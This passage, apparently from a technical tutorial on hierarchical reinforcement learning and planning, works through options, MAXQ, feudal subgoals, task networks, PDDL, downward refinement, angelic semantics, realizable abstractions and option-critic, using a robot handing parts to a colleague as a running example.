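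Liu and Jing prove that constant reconsideration is optimal for two-level hierarchies, provided the high-level policy is already optimal for some way of running the subtasks. With more levels, it can lower the return, because lower tasks may have different rewards from the tasks above them. Constant reconsideration also takes more computation. These results assume that the state includes everything that affects what happens next. If a colleague is already reaching for the part, and the state doesn't record what the colleague expects, the robot won't account for the disruption it would cause by turning away.

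### MAXQ and the two kinds of optimality

With options, the designer or a learning algorithm must provide a policy for each abstract action. In MAXQ, the designer instead specifies when each subtask ends and which smaller tasks it may use, and the agent learns the policies. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) also gives each subtask a *pseudo-reward*, an artificial reward that indicates how desirable each of its possible end states is. The agent uses pseudo-rewards only while learning.

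The method rests on splitting a value in two. Suppose that subtask i is under way in state s and calls a smaller task a. Then

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a),

where V(a, s) is the expected reward while a runs and C(i, s, a), the *completion function*, is the expected reward from then until i is finished. V(a, s) can be split in the same way, down to a primitive action.

Dietterich demonstrates this with a taxi on a grid of 25 squares. Every action costs 1, and delivering the passenger earns 20. The whole task consists of "get" and "put", and both use a "navigate" subtask. Suppose the taxi is one square from the passenger, and the trip to the destination takes seven moves. The value of this state is the sum of four numbers:

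- −1 for the move to the passenger's square
- 0 for completing "navigate", which that move finishes
- −1 for completing "get", which still needs the pickup
- 12 for completing the whole task, which is the 20 for delivery minus seven moves and the putdown.

The total is 10. Because "navigate" has its own value function, the agent can learn it once and use it for both halves of the job. While navigating, it can also ignore where the passenger eventually wants to go.

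But solving every subtask well doesn't guarantee a good overall result. In another of Dietterich's examples, a robot must leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room. Each move earns a reward of −1. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. The designer defines an "exit" subtask, which ends at either door, and assigns both doors a pseudo-reward of 0.

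Suppose the robot is 1 move from the lower door and 3 from the upper one. "Exit" takes the lower door because it is nearer, and the whole trip takes 1 + 6 = 7 moves. Leaving by the upper door would have taken 3 + 2 = 5. Both "exit" and the subtask that crosses the second room take the shortest path from where they start. The top level can't correct the mistake because it can only call "exit", which doesn't let it specify a door.

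The policy that uses the lower door is *recursively optimal*: each subtask's policy is the best one given the policies of the subtasks below it. A *hierarchically optimal* policy yields the most reward of any policy the hierarchy allows, and here it uses the upper door. MAXQ is designed to reach only recursive optimality. Learning to choose among a fixed set of options leads to hierarchical optimality, as does learning in hierarchical abstract machines.

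The designer can fix the example by setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one. The totals for "Exit" are then −3 − 2 = −5 through the upper door and −1 − 6 = −7 through the lower one, so the agent correctly chooses the upper door. But the designer must then know what each door is worth, which is part of what the agent was supposed to learn. Alternatively, the designer can define two exit subtasks that favour different doors and let the top level choose between them.

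The weaker guarantee lets the agent reuse "exit" wherever the goal is. To choose the right door every time, the subtask's policy would have to depend on the goal's location and so cover many more states. Similarly, a robot in the workshop that learns to put down a screwdriver as quickly as possible can do so in any job, but it may leave the screwdriver where its colleague needs space for the part.

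Dietterich's experiments show that leaving out irrelevant detail can greatly speed up hierarchical learning. In one navigation task, MAXQ learned about three times as fast as ordinary Q-learning, which has no hierarchy, but much more slowly when each subtask had to use the full state. In a larger maze with almost no detail to leave out, MAXQ was still about ten times as fast as Q-learning. However, the two learners explored that maze by different rules, so the hierarchy may not account for the whole difference.

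A badly defined subtask can also make the agent loop forever. Suppose that the robot in the two-room example can also move west, and that the subtask for the second room succeeds when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. A door is nearer than the goal from most cells, so the robot goes back through it. "Exit" then sends it into the second room again, and the cycle repeats. The designer can prevent this by counting only reaching the goal as success.

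### Naming a target state

In feudal learning, a manager can set target states as tasks. Klissarov and colleagues describe the manager as working from a simplified view of the state that omits details only the low level needs. A common modern version trains a single *goal-conditioned policy*, π(a | s, g), which takes the current state s and a target g. The low level might receive a reward of 1 on reaching g and 0 otherwise.

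A single policy that takes the target state as input suits a robot that may have to go to any of a thousand positions, because nobody has to build a separate option for each one. The high level can even choose a target that never came up in training. But the target it chooses may be unreachable, and a policy that generalises well to nearby targets may fail on a distant one.

The high level also needs to account for the penalty for reaching each target. In the feudal learner that Dietterich compared with MAXQ, each level chose its action without using the lower levels' estimates of this penalty. Suppose one bench gives the robot a reward of 10 but has a penalty of 6 for reaching it, and another gives 9 with a penalty of 2. A high level that compares only the rewards will pick the first bench and end up with 4 instead of 7.

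When the robot works with a partner, the designer has to choose the target carefully. "Be at the bench" is easy to test, but the low level can satisfy it by putting the robot where the colleague needs to stand. "The colleague is holding the part" is closer to what the designer wants, but the robot can't bring that about alone. If the low level is rewarded only when this happens, it will sometimes get no reward for a perfect attempt because the colleague was busy.

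### Writing down the recipe

Often a person already knows how to do the job. In a hierarchical task network, that person can write the procedure as a method, and the planner only has to choose among the methods and fit them together. A method for handing over a part might apply when the robot holds the part and the colleague has a free hand. It would list these steps:

1. The robot and the colleague go to the bench, in either order.
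2. The robot holds out the part.
3. The colleague grips it.
4. The robot lets go.

A second method could apply when the colleague's hands are full. The robot then puts the part on the bench, and the colleague picks it up later.

Every plan made from the first method puts the colleague's grip before the robot's release. A learning agent might discover this order only after dropping a few parts. But the planner can use only the methods it has. If the bench is covered in tools and no method includes clearing it, the planner may find no plan, even though the robot can move tools. Flexible methods also make planning harder. In the most general form of task-network planning, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists, so practical systems restrict how methods may refer to one another.

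A method's name doesn't guarantee its result. The planner treats a compound task as done when its steps are done, so a method called "help the colleague" can succeed even if its steps don't help the colleague. Some task networks also allow *goal tasks*, which let the designer require a result by specifying a condition that must become true.

### Free text and explicit effects

A person or a language model can also write the plan in ordinary sentences, such as "take the coffee to the office". Klissarov and colleagues include language and program code among the ways to label an option, and note that people can often understand such labels. Something still has to translate the sentence into a policy, and the sentence alone doesn't specify when the action is allowed or what it will change.

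The *Planning Domain Definition Language*, or PDDL, is a standard notation for stating both. Like the operators in STRIPS, an action in PDDL has preconditions and effects. Illanes, Yan and colleagues, in *Leveraging Symbolic Planning Models in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, use actions of this kind for a robot that delivers coffee:

| Action | Precondition | Effects | What the robot should observe |
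|---|---|---|---|
| get coffee | none | it has coffee | the coffee machine |
| deliver coffee | it has coffee | it has delivered coffee and no longer has any | the office |

A program can use this table to reject a plan that delivers the coffee before fetching it. It can also work out that two deliveries need two trips to the machine, because the first delivery uses up the coffee. A good language model may reach the same conclusions from the sentence, but it has to interpret the sentence, and someone else may interpret it differently. Checking a plan against explicit effects gives the same answer no matter who runs the check.

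The effects also show which steps can be done in either order. If the robot must deliver both coffee and mail, it can fetch either one first. Illanes and colleagues use a *partial-order plan*, which fixes the order of steps only where it matters. They then let the learning agent choose only among options that would advance the plan.

A shorter paper on the same method, *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on new tasks in the office and in a grid based on Minecraft. All the agents had the same pretrained options. An agent that followed one fixed sequence improved quickly and then levelled off. Agents that could choose any option needed up to ten times as many training steps to match it. The agent restricted by the partial-order plan learned fastest and ended with the best results. The researchers supplied the symbolic descriptions, so the comparison doesn't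 include the work of writing them.

As in STRIPS, the robot's actions may not have the effects listed in the table. The notation also leaves out anything that has no symbol. "Give her the part without rushing her" is a clear request to a person, but a planner will not account for "without rushing her" unless somebody defines a condition for it.

### Which kind to use

The table compares the six representations. Its third column assumes that the designer has set each one up correctly.

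| Abstract action | Who supplies the structure | What the high level can rely on | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option | A designer or a learning algorithm | The expected reward and end states, if the model is accurate | Whether the option may start and whether it has stopped |
| MAXQ subtask | A designer defines the subtasks, and the agent learns the policies | After successful learning, each policy is the best one given those below it | Whether the subtask is over and whether it ended in a goal state |
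| Feudal subgoal | The high level picks a target, and the low level learns to reach it | Nothing, until tests show which targets the low level can reach | Whether the agent is in the target state |
| Task-network method | Usually a person | Every plan follows the written recipe | The choice and order of steps |
| PDDL action | A person or a program | The plan reaches its goal if the stated effects are true | Whether each precondition holds and the effects add up to the goal |
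| Free text | A person or a language model | Nothing beyond what the interpreter can deliver | Only what someone has turned into a test |

For the handover, a designer could sensibly combine several of these. The arm movements suit options, because the designer can run them repeatedly and measure how often they work. Driving to arbitrary positions suits a goal-conditioned policy. The sequence of gripping and releasing belongs in a method, since people already know the right order and mistakes have serious consequences. PDDL actions are useful above that level, where the robot gets a different list of jobs every day and nobody can write a method for each list. MAXQ makes most sense if the same subtask appears in many jobs and most of the room is irrelevant to it. The colleague can still make requests in plain English, as long as the robot translates them into conditions it can test before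 it acts.

Klissarov and colleagues point out that a hierarchical agent can also be a single neural network whose options or goals are encoded only implicitly in its parameters. Such an agent may perform well, but it has no explicit starting set or target for a checker to inspect.

### What an option is for

An option has three parts, which specify where it can start, how it acts and when it stops. Klissarov and colleagues note that this definition doesn't require options to pursue any objective, although many methods for building options give them one.

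An option's stopping condition doesn't always define its purpose. "Open the door" stops when the door is open, but Sutton and colleagues also describe an option for docking with a battery charger, which could stop either when the robot has docked or when it has lost sight of the charger. The high level can't determine whether the robot is charging just from the fact that this option has stopped, so the designer has to specify which ending counts as success.

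Sutton and colleagues add this information separately, by assigning a *subgoal value* to each state where the option can end. To train a hallway option, they give 1 to the target hallway and 0 to the other hallway and everywhere else outside the room. A learning algorithm can use these values to learn how to reach the target hallway, but they don't include the agent's reason for being there. The option would be the same whether the agent went there to let a partner pass or to block the partner's way.

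The coffee robot has the same problem. Illanes and colleagues found that delivering coffee, delivering mail and visiting the office all became a single option, because each one ends when the robot observes the office. A robot meets that stopping condition whether or not it brings coffee. To distinguish the two cases, the symbolic plan has to keep track of whether the robot has been to the coffee machine since its last visit to the office.

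The plan should state an option's purpose at each step that uses it. An option that opens the gripper at the bench stops the same way whether the part is in the colleague's hand or on the floor, so the handover step should include the condition "the colleague is holding the part".

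## Testing whether an abstract plan can be carried out

If a plan includes the condition "the colleague is holding the part", a program can later check whether the robot has met it, but including the condition doesn't show that any sequence of movements leads there. The designer would like to know whether one exists before the robot sets off. Working out every movement in advance would answer this, but would use up the computing time that the abstract plan was supposed to save.

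### Plans that always have a refinement

A hierarchy has the *downward refinement property* if, whenever a problem has a concrete solution, the planner can refine every abstract solution into a concrete one. The planner can then keep the first abstract plan it finds and never go back for another. Knoblock's reduction from exponential to linear search depends on this property.

Suppose the robot is in a storeroom, its colleague is in the workshop, and two doors connect the rooms. An abstract planner that ignores whether doors are open will accept both "go through the left door" and "go through the right door". If both doors have working handles, the planner can refine either plan by inserting "open the door". If someone has bolted the left door from the other side, only the right-door plan can be refined, so the hierarchy lacks the property. If both doors were bolted, the problem would have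 no concrete solution, so neither plan would violate the property.

Bacchus and Yang count a plan as a refinement only if removing the lower-level conditions, and any steps included only to achieve them, gives back the abstract plan. Without this requirement, a planner could discard the left-door plan, send the robot through the right door and call the result a refinement, and every hierarchy would have the property.

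They also give a test that a program can run before planning starts. For each pair of actions that could be consecutive in an abstract plan, the program searches for a short sequence of lower-level actions to bridge them. The bridge must supply everything the second action needs without changing anything represented at the higher level. If the program finds a bridge for every pair at every level, the hierarchy has the property. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the hierarchy lacks the property, because a longer bridge might exist, and the computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the maximum length allowed.

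Logicians get a similar guarantee from a *sound abstraction*. According to *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025), if the high-level theory in a sound abstraction implies that a sequence of actions can be executed and achieves some condition, the low-level theory implies the same of some refinement of that sequence. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) proves that a planner with a sound abstraction can refine the actions one at a time without having to revise earlier choices. Somebody must first write both theories and prove that the abstraction is sound, which is difficult when a robot's environment includes a colleague.

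### When only some plans are refinable

Bacchus and Yang considered the downward refinement property too strong for most practical hierarchies, so they also analysed what happens without it. They modelled the search as a tree in which each node is a complete plan at some level of detail and its B children are its possible refinements at the next level. Each plan is refinable with probability p, independently of the others. The planner works down from the top and backtracks whenever it reaches a plan that it can't refine.

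A plan has on average Bp refinable children, about (Bp)² refinable grandchildren, and so on. The table shows the effect in a hierarchy with five levels and B = 10. The last column gives how many times more search is needed, in Bacchus and Yang's analysis, than in a hierarchy where every plan is refinable. These factors are orders of magnitude and leave out constants.

| Chance p that a plan is refinable | Refinable children, Bp | Refinable descendants four levels down | Growth in search cost |
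|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.06 | none |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 625 | 625 |
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 | none |

If p is 1, there are no dead ends, so the planner can follow any branch to the bottom and needs only one of the 10,000 descendants. If Bp is below 1, dead ends are common, and the planner may have to try about half the alternatives at each level before it finds one that works. It can discard the others quickly, though, because the dead ends are shallow. Between these extremes, a hopeless plan can have many refinable descendants, and the planner may examine hundreds of them before it abandons the hopeless one. Bacchus and Yang (1992), in *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving*, call this range a phase boundary and conclude that abstraction doesn't necessarily help there.

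The range of low p where search takes little computation has little practical use. An abstract plan often has many possible refinements, and with B = 1,000 the chance of refinement would have to be below 0.1% to fall in this range. Bacchus and Yang began their analysis after experiments with two planners, ABSTRIPS and ABTWEAK. In these experiments, abstraction made the search faster only if most abstract plans were refinable. In other hierarchies it sometimes made the search slower.

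However, the factor of 625 is too high if plans fail independently. To calculate the work spent on a dead end, Bacchus and Yang assume that the plan at its top is refinable with probability p. But a plan at the top of a dead end is less likely than other plans to be refinable. With p = 0.5 and B = 10, a plan can be a dead end because it isn't refinable, which has probability 0.5. Or it can be refinable but have ten children that are all dead ends, which has a probability of about 0.5 × 0.5¹⁰, or 0.0005. So the top plan is refinable in only about one dead end in a thousand, while the formula assumes that it is refinable in half of them.

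The large penalty makes more sense if plans share a flaw that the planner discovers late. Suppose every plan for a handover uses the same bench, which is covered in tools that only the most detailed level represents. The planner can then refine the route, grip and timing in hundreds of ways before it finds that all of them fail. Bacchus and Yang found that when p, the chance of refinement, varies between levels, a hierarchy usually does better if p rises on the way down, because the planner then wastes less work on plans that fail late in refinement. A designer who doubts that the bench will be clear should therefore put "the bench is clear" in the abstract plan.

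### Refinable plans that are far too long

A planner can also find a refinement every time and still produce a very poor plan. *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 1995) proves this with a puzzle that is easiest to picture as a row of switches.

Suppose four switches, A1, A2, B1 and B2, all start off. The planner can flip A1 and A2 at any time, B1 only while both A switches are on, and B2 only while both A switches are off. The goal is to have B1 and B2 on. The shortest plan takes four steps. It turns on B2 first, while the A switches are off, and then A1, A2 and B1.

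Now suppose each level of the hierarchy covers one switch. If B2 is at the top, the planner turns it on first and finds the four-step plan. If B1 is at the top, the planner turns on A1, A2 and B1, then has to turn A1 and A2 off again before it can turn on B2, for a total of six steps. Both hierarchies have the downward refinement property, so the planner never has to discard an abstract plan with either one.

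The gap widens if the B switches control a third pair in the same way. The good hierarchy then needs 6 steps and the bad one 14, because each change to the third pair requires resetting the B switches, and each change to a B switch requires resetting the A switches. With n switches, the good hierarchy gives a plan of n steps and the bad one gives 2^(n/2 + 1) − 2. For 40 switches, that is 40 steps against 2,097,150. The planner also takes exponentially longer to find the longer plan. A standard planner without levels can solve the puzzle in polynomial time if it gives priority to reusing steps already in its plan.

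Knoblock's program ALPINE may choose either hierarchy, because its rules leave the order of B1 and B2 open. Bacchus and Yang's program HIGHPOINT improves on ALPINE by sampling pairs of actions to estimate how often refinement succeeds, but refinement always succeeds here, so the estimates can't distinguish the good hierarchy from the bad one. Bäckström and Jonsson prove that finding the order that allows the shortest plan is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Unless P = NP, no fast method can even guarantee an order that keeps the plan within a fixed multiple of the shortest length.

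These are worst cases, and Bäckström and Jonsson still consider such hierarchies useful for many problems. But a designer who has shown that every plan is refinable should also compare the lengths of some refined plans with those of plans found by direct search, at least on problems small enough to solve both ways.

### Bounding what an action can reach

The tests so far apply to a whole hierarchy, but a robot with one job only needs to know whether its current plan will work. *Angelic semantics*, developed by Marthi, Russell and Wolfe, can sometimes answer this without refining the plan. It describes an abstract action by the set of states the agent could reach through the action's possible refinements. It is called angelic because the planner chooses the refinement itself, so it can count on getting whichever reachable state suits it best. If an opponent chose, the planner would have to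 prepare for the worst one.

Calculating the exact set of reachable states can take as much work as refining the action, so the planner uses two approximations. The *lower set* contains only states that the agent can definitely reach, though it may leave some out. The *upper set* contains every state the agent can reach and may include some it can't. To find the lower set for a sequence of actions, the planner starts with the lower set of the first action, finds the second action's lower set from each of those states, and combines the results. It finds the upper set in the same way, using the upper set of each action.

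The planner can then compare both sets with the goal:

- If the lower set contains a goal state, the plan has a refinement that works.
- If the upper set contains no goal state, every refinement fails, and the planner can discard the plan.
- Otherwise the planner has to refine at least one action to find out.

Suppose the robot plans to carry a part from the storeroom to a bench and then pass it on. The state is the part's location.

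| Action | Definitely reachable | Possibly reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Carry, from the storeroom | bench 1, bench 2 | bench 1, bench 2, bench 3 |
| Pass on, from bench 1 | shelf | shelf |
| Pass on, from bench 2 | colleague's hand | colleague's hand, shelf |
| Pass on, from bench 3 | drawer | drawer |

After "carry", the lower set is benches 1 and 2. From those benches, the robot can definitely pass the part on to the shelf or the colleague's hand, so the shelf and the hand make up the lower set for the whole plan. The upper set also includes the drawer, because the robot might be able to reach bench 3.

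If the goal is to get the part into the colleague's hand, the plan works. The planner can commit to it and have the low level use bench 2 before planning any arm movements. If the goal is to get the part into the spray booth, no refinement works, because the booth isn't in the upper set. If the goal is the drawer, the planner has to refine "carry" far enough to determine whether the robot can reach bench 3.

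A planner that commits only to plans it has proved workable never gets stuck with one it can't refine. This holds however many other plans in the hierarchy can't be refined, because the proof relies only on the descriptions of the actions. Those descriptions must be both correct and precise. If the table wrongly lists bench 2 as definitely reachable, the proof is invalid. If the upper sets are too large and the lower sets too small, nearly every plan is left undecided and the planner has to refine them all.

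*Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, a doctoral thesis from Berkeley, adds upper and lower bounds on a plan's cost. If one workable plan costs at most 12 and another costs at least 15, the planner can drop the second without refining either. The thesis uses these bounds in a search algorithm, DASH-A*, which can find the best plan the hierarchy allows (a "hierarchically optimal" plan) exponentially faster than earlier algorithms.

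A partner makes the angelic assumption harder to justify. If the colleague decides whether bench 2 is free, the robot can't choose to end up there. Bench 2 then belongs in the lower set only if the robot can reach it whatever the colleague does, or if the designer assumes the colleague will keep it clear. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) handles actions whose outcome the agent doesn't control by replacing the fixed sequence with a strategy, which gives the agent's next action for each outcome. It proves that, under a stated constraint on how the two levels correspond, a strategy that works at the high level has a refinement that works at the low level.

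### Plans with uncertain outcomes

If a robot's wheels slip, knowing that it can reach the bench tells us little, because it might get there only once in a hundred attempts or only after an hour. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) compares the two levels by probability and time as well as reachability.

The method starts with a *state mapping*, which assigns every low-level state to one abstract state, as a floor plan assigns every cell to a room. The abstract level has its own model, with actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a discount factor. Rewards at both levels lie between 0 and 1. Each abstract action needs an option that starts when the agent enters a room and stops when it leaves. The *entry states* are the cells where the agent can arrive from a particular neighbouring room. The *exit states* are the cells just outside the room that the agent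 can reach in one move from inside.

The entry state matters because it affects how far the agent still has to go. Suppose the agent wants to leave a room through the north door, which is 11 steps away if it came in from the east room and 21 steps away if it came in from the south room. With a discount factor of 0.95, reaching the north room is worth 0.95¹¹, or about 0.57, for an agent from the east and 0.95²¹, or about 0.34, for an agent from the south. Because no single value is right for both, the abstract model takes into account the previous room as well as the current one, so it can store a separate value for each case.

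This doesn't help if both entry cells border the same room. The abstract model then has to use one number for both, and that number will be wrong for at least one of them.

To say how wrong it may be, let Ĥ(s′) be the abstract model's figure for reaching the neighbouring room s′, which is the probability of getting there with a discount for the time it takes. Let H(s′) be the figure that an option actually achieves from one entry state. Similarly, let V̂ be the reward that the abstract model predicts inside the room, and V the reward that the option collects there. The option is an (α, β)-*realisation* of the abstract action if it meets two conditions from every entry state:

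(1 − γ)(V̂ − V) ≤ α

(1 − γ)(Ĥ(s′) − H(s′)) ≤ β for every other room s′,

where γ is the low-level discount factor. The whole abstraction is (α, β)-*realisable* if every abstract action has such an option.

Suppose the abstract model gives 0.6 for reaching the north room from either entry cell. The option falls short of this by 0.03 from the nearer cell and by 0.26 from the farther one. Multiplying by 1 − γ = 0.05 reduces these shortfalls to about 0.002 and 0.013. If β is 0.01, the option passes from the nearer cell but fails from the farther one, so it is not a realisation.

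Both conditions limit only how far an option may fall short of the prediction, so collecting more reward or reaching some other room more often than predicted doesn't make an option fail. Neither can reduce the total reward below the prediction, since no reward is negative. But the test won't detect that a robot sometimes wanders into its colleague's workspace, unless the robot loses reward somewhere else by doing so.

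### Learning options that meet the conditions

Once the abstract model has fixed the figures, the agent can learn each option as a *constrained Markov decision process*. This is an ordinary decision process with extra reward functions, each of which must reach a minimum value. Here the agent maximises the reward it collects inside the room. For each neighbouring room, an extra reward function pays 1 when the agent arrives there, and its minimum is the abstract model's figure less the allowed shortfall:

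H(s′) ≥ Ĥ(s′) − β / (1 − γ).

With Ĥ = 0.6, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the minimum is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Among the options that meet this minimum for reaching the north room, the agent learns the one that collects the most reward on the way. The designer can use any existing algorithm for constrained problems.

To make learning practical, Cipollone and colleagues require the option to meet the minimum only on average over the entry states, rather than from each one. If the agent uses the two entry cells equally often, the average of 0.57 and 0.34 is about 0.46, and the option passes. But this average depends on what the agent does in the previous room. If it later learns a new option there and starts to arrive at the farther cell nine times out of ten, the average drops to about 0.36 and the old option no longer passes. Cipollone and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that options remain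 valid as the agent adds new ones.

Their algorithm, RARL, plans with the abstract model and learns an option the first time the plan needs one. If the option yields clearly less reward than the model predicted, RARL lowers the prediction and plans again. In the worst case, it has to learn an option for every combination of previous room, current room and abstract action. With ten rooms and four actions, that is 10 × 10 × 4 = 400 options. It needs fewer if some rooms are equivalent and can share options. Cipollone and colleagues prove that the number of training episodes needed grows only polynomially.

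### How much reward the guarantee protects

If an abstraction is (α, β)-realisable, the agent can follow any abstract policy by running the matching options, and the resulting value will be close to what the abstract model predicts. That value may still be low, since a model that predicts no reward and no progress is easy to realise because every option does at least as well. Cipollone and colleagues therefore also require the abstraction to be *admissible*, which means that whatever an option can achieve, the model predicts at least as much for some abstract action. The best abstract value is then at least as high as the best value any low-level policy can achieve.

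Together, the two requirements limit how much the agent can lose by planning at the abstract level. If it realises the best abstract policy, its value is within ε of the best possible, where

ε = (α(1 − γ̄) + βS) / ((1 − γ)²(1 − γ̄)).

Here γ̄ is the abstract discount factor and S is the number of abstract states.

With γ = 0.95, γ̄ = 0.9, ten abstract states, and tolerances of α = β = 0.01, the numerator is 0.001 + 0.1 = 0.101 and the denominator is 0.0025 × 0.1 = 0.00025, so ε is 404. An agent that earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of only 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20, so even a policy that earns nothing would satisfy this guarantee.

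The guarantee limits the loss to 1 only if both tolerances drop to about 0.000025. An option may then fall short of a figure of 0.6 by only 0.0005, while a single extra step lowers the figure by 0.03, about sixty times as much.

A tolerance of 0.01 is loose because the shortfall is multiplied by 1 − γ, which is 0.05 here. The largest possible shortfall in reaching another room is 1, which scales to 0.05, so an option that never left the room would pass with β = 0.05. Even at 0.01, the test can fail to detect the mistake in Dietterich's two-door example. An abstract model that treats the doors as the same would have to use the figure for the upper door, which is 2 moves from the goal and gives 0.95², or about 0.90. From the lower door, 6 moves away, the best option achieves 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. The shortfall of 0.17 scales to about 0.008, which is within the tolerance.

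Part of the problem is that the formula assumes the worst about the building. The proof adds up a possible shortfall for every abstract state, although most rooms have only a few neighbours. It also allows for a new shortfall at every step, as if the agent crossed a room in one move. Suppose instead that each room has two neighbours, the model correctly gives a figure of 0 for all the others, and every crossing takes at least 10 steps. Each option can then lose at most

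0.01/0.05 + (2 × 0.01)/(0.05 × 0.1) = 0.2 + 4 = 4.2.

Each later option starts at least 10 steps after the one before, so its loss counts for at most 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, times as much. The total loss is at most 4.2 / (1 − 0.6), or about 10.5. With the same tolerances of 0.01, the proof now guarantees about half of the maximum value of 20, and tolerances of about 0.001 would limit the loss to 1. A designer who knows the layout should redo the calculation this way before deciding that the guarantee is useless.

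The theorem is valuable even when the limits it gives are too large to use, because it lets the agent test each option separately, inside one room, and still limit the loss of the whole plan. The formula doesn't include the size of the low-level problem, so the limit is the same for a floor with a hundred cells or a million. The loss approaches zero as the tolerances do.

But the theorem assumes that someone has supplied an abstract model that is optimistic enough to be admissible, yet whose transition probabilities the low level can achieve within β. RARL can correct rewards that are too high, but it can't correct those probabilities or change the state mapping. If the mapping is poor, there may be no model that meets both requirements.

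For a handover, the mapping has to separate the situations that matter to the partner. Suppose it combines "the colleague is watching" and "the colleague is looking away" into one abstract state, "at the bench". An admissible model must predict the quick handover possible when the colleague is watching. If the colleague is looking away, no option can match that prediction, however long the robot trains. The designer can fix this by splitting the state in two, but each additional abstract state weakens the general guarantee. Going from ten states to eleven raises the permitted loss from 404 to 444 unless the designer also tightens the tolerances. Treating every low-level state as its own abstract state makes the abstraction perfectly realisable, but leaves the planner with the original problem to solve.

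## Training the high and low levels to work together

The guarantees for a realisable abstraction assume that an option stays valid once the agent has learned it. This assumption fails if the agent learns both levels at once, because the high level chooses subgoals while the low level is still learning to reach them. *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues, 2019) compares the levels to two agents that learn side by side, each changing the problem the other has to solve.

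### Experience that goes out of date

Suppose a robot's high level sets a new subgoal every four steps. Early in training, it sets a subgoal 4 metres to the east, but the low level moves the robot only 2 metres. The agent records that a 4-metre subgoal produces 2 metres of movement. Once the low level has learned to cover the full distance, that record is out of date, and a high level that still learns from it will overshoot.

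The agent could discard old records and learn only from fresh ones, but it would then need far more practice. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the old records instead. In their system, HIRO, a subgoal is a desired change in the state. When the high level reuses a record, HIRO replaces the subgoal with one that would make the current low level likely to repeat the old actions. It gives each candidate subgoal g the score

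−½ Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, gᵢ)‖²,

where aᵢ is the action the robot took at step i, gᵢ is the part of the subgoal still to be covered, and μ(sᵢ, gᵢ) is what the current low level would do in that state. HIRO compares ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change that actually happened, and eight random ones near that change.

In the example, the robot moved half a metre on each of the four steps, or 2 metres in total. The improved low level would start with a 1-metre step if given the 4-metre subgoal, but would take half-metre steps throughout if given a 2-metre one. HIRO therefore changes the recorded subgoal from 4 metres to 2, so that the record matches how the improved low level would act.

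With this correction, simulated four-legged robots learned to push blocks aside and use them as bridges from a few million samples, equivalent to a few days of real-time practice. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) later found that relabelling sped up learning in a U-shaped maze, and that HIRO's version worked better than one based on hindsight.

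Relabelling corrects only for changes in the robot's own low level. If the colleague used to wait at the east bench and now waits at the west one, the recorded outcome is out of date, and replacing the subgoal won't fix it.

### Options that shrink to a single step

HIRO's high level chooses a new subgoal at fixed intervals. Option-critic, an earlier method from Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, also learns when to stop. The designer chooses only the number of options, and the agent learns everything else about them from the task reward. On reaching state s, it compares the value of continuing option o with the value of choosing again:

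A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s).

Learning raises the probability of stopping there when A is negative and lowers it when A is positive. On the four-room floor, the options tended to stop near doorways without being programmed to. When the goal moved, the agent recovered faster than two learners without options.

However, Nachum and colleagues note that such methods often end up with options that stop at every step, or with one option that runs for the whole episode. A designer can detect both problems by logging how long options last and how often the agent uses each one.

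The first kind of collapse follows from the formula. If V(s) is the value of the best available option, no option can be worth more than V(s), so A is never positive. Learning can then raise the probability of stopping but never lower it. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) found in *When Waiting is not an Option* that this probability quickly reached 100% in Atari games.

Adding a *deliberation cost* η for stopping an option replaces A with A + η in the learning rule. Suppose the best option is worth 5.00 and the current one 4.99. A is then −0.01, so without the cost the agent learns to stop. With η = 0.02, A + η is +0.01 and the agent learns to continue. In the game Hero, one version of the method scored 2,625 without the cost, 20,100 with η = 0.02, and 13,490 with η = 0.03. The best η depends on the size of the rewards, so it has to be tuned for each task.

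Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, instead let the cost vary with the situation. It equals the current option's lead over the best alternative, or zero if it has no lead. In a pinball task whose target had moved, their agent succeeded in 52% of its first ten episodes, compared with 18% with a fixed cost. The agent can't learn this cost by maximising its return after costs, because it would set the cost to zero.

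Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, question whether option-critic owed its success to longer-lasting options. On the four-room floor, going from one option to eight cut the expected journey from about 963 steps to 117. When they forced every option to stop after each step, it still fell to 123.

They traced the effect to a fault in the low level. The original settings amplified early feedback so strongly that an option locked onto the first action that looked good in a state and stopped learning there. A typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about three fifths of the states, regardless of the number of options. But the chance that every option was stuck on a wrong action in a given state fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight.

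In a version of the task with a reward only at the goal, Liu and Jing fixed the fault directly by having the low level act at random 10% of the time during the second half of training. An agent with a single option then needed 55.4 steps instead of 306.7, about as many as an agent with eight options needed without the random actions. If adding options improves an agent, the designer should check how well the low level explores before attributing the improvement to the hierarchy.

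### Subgoals the low level can't reach

If a subgoal leads to a poor result, it may have been a bad choice, or it may have been a good choice that the low level couldn't reach. A high level that learns only from the task reward can't tell which. Kreidieh and colleagues therefore add the low level's return to the high level's objective:

J = J_high + λ J_low,

where J_low is higher when the low level gets closer to its subgoals and λ sets how much this counts.

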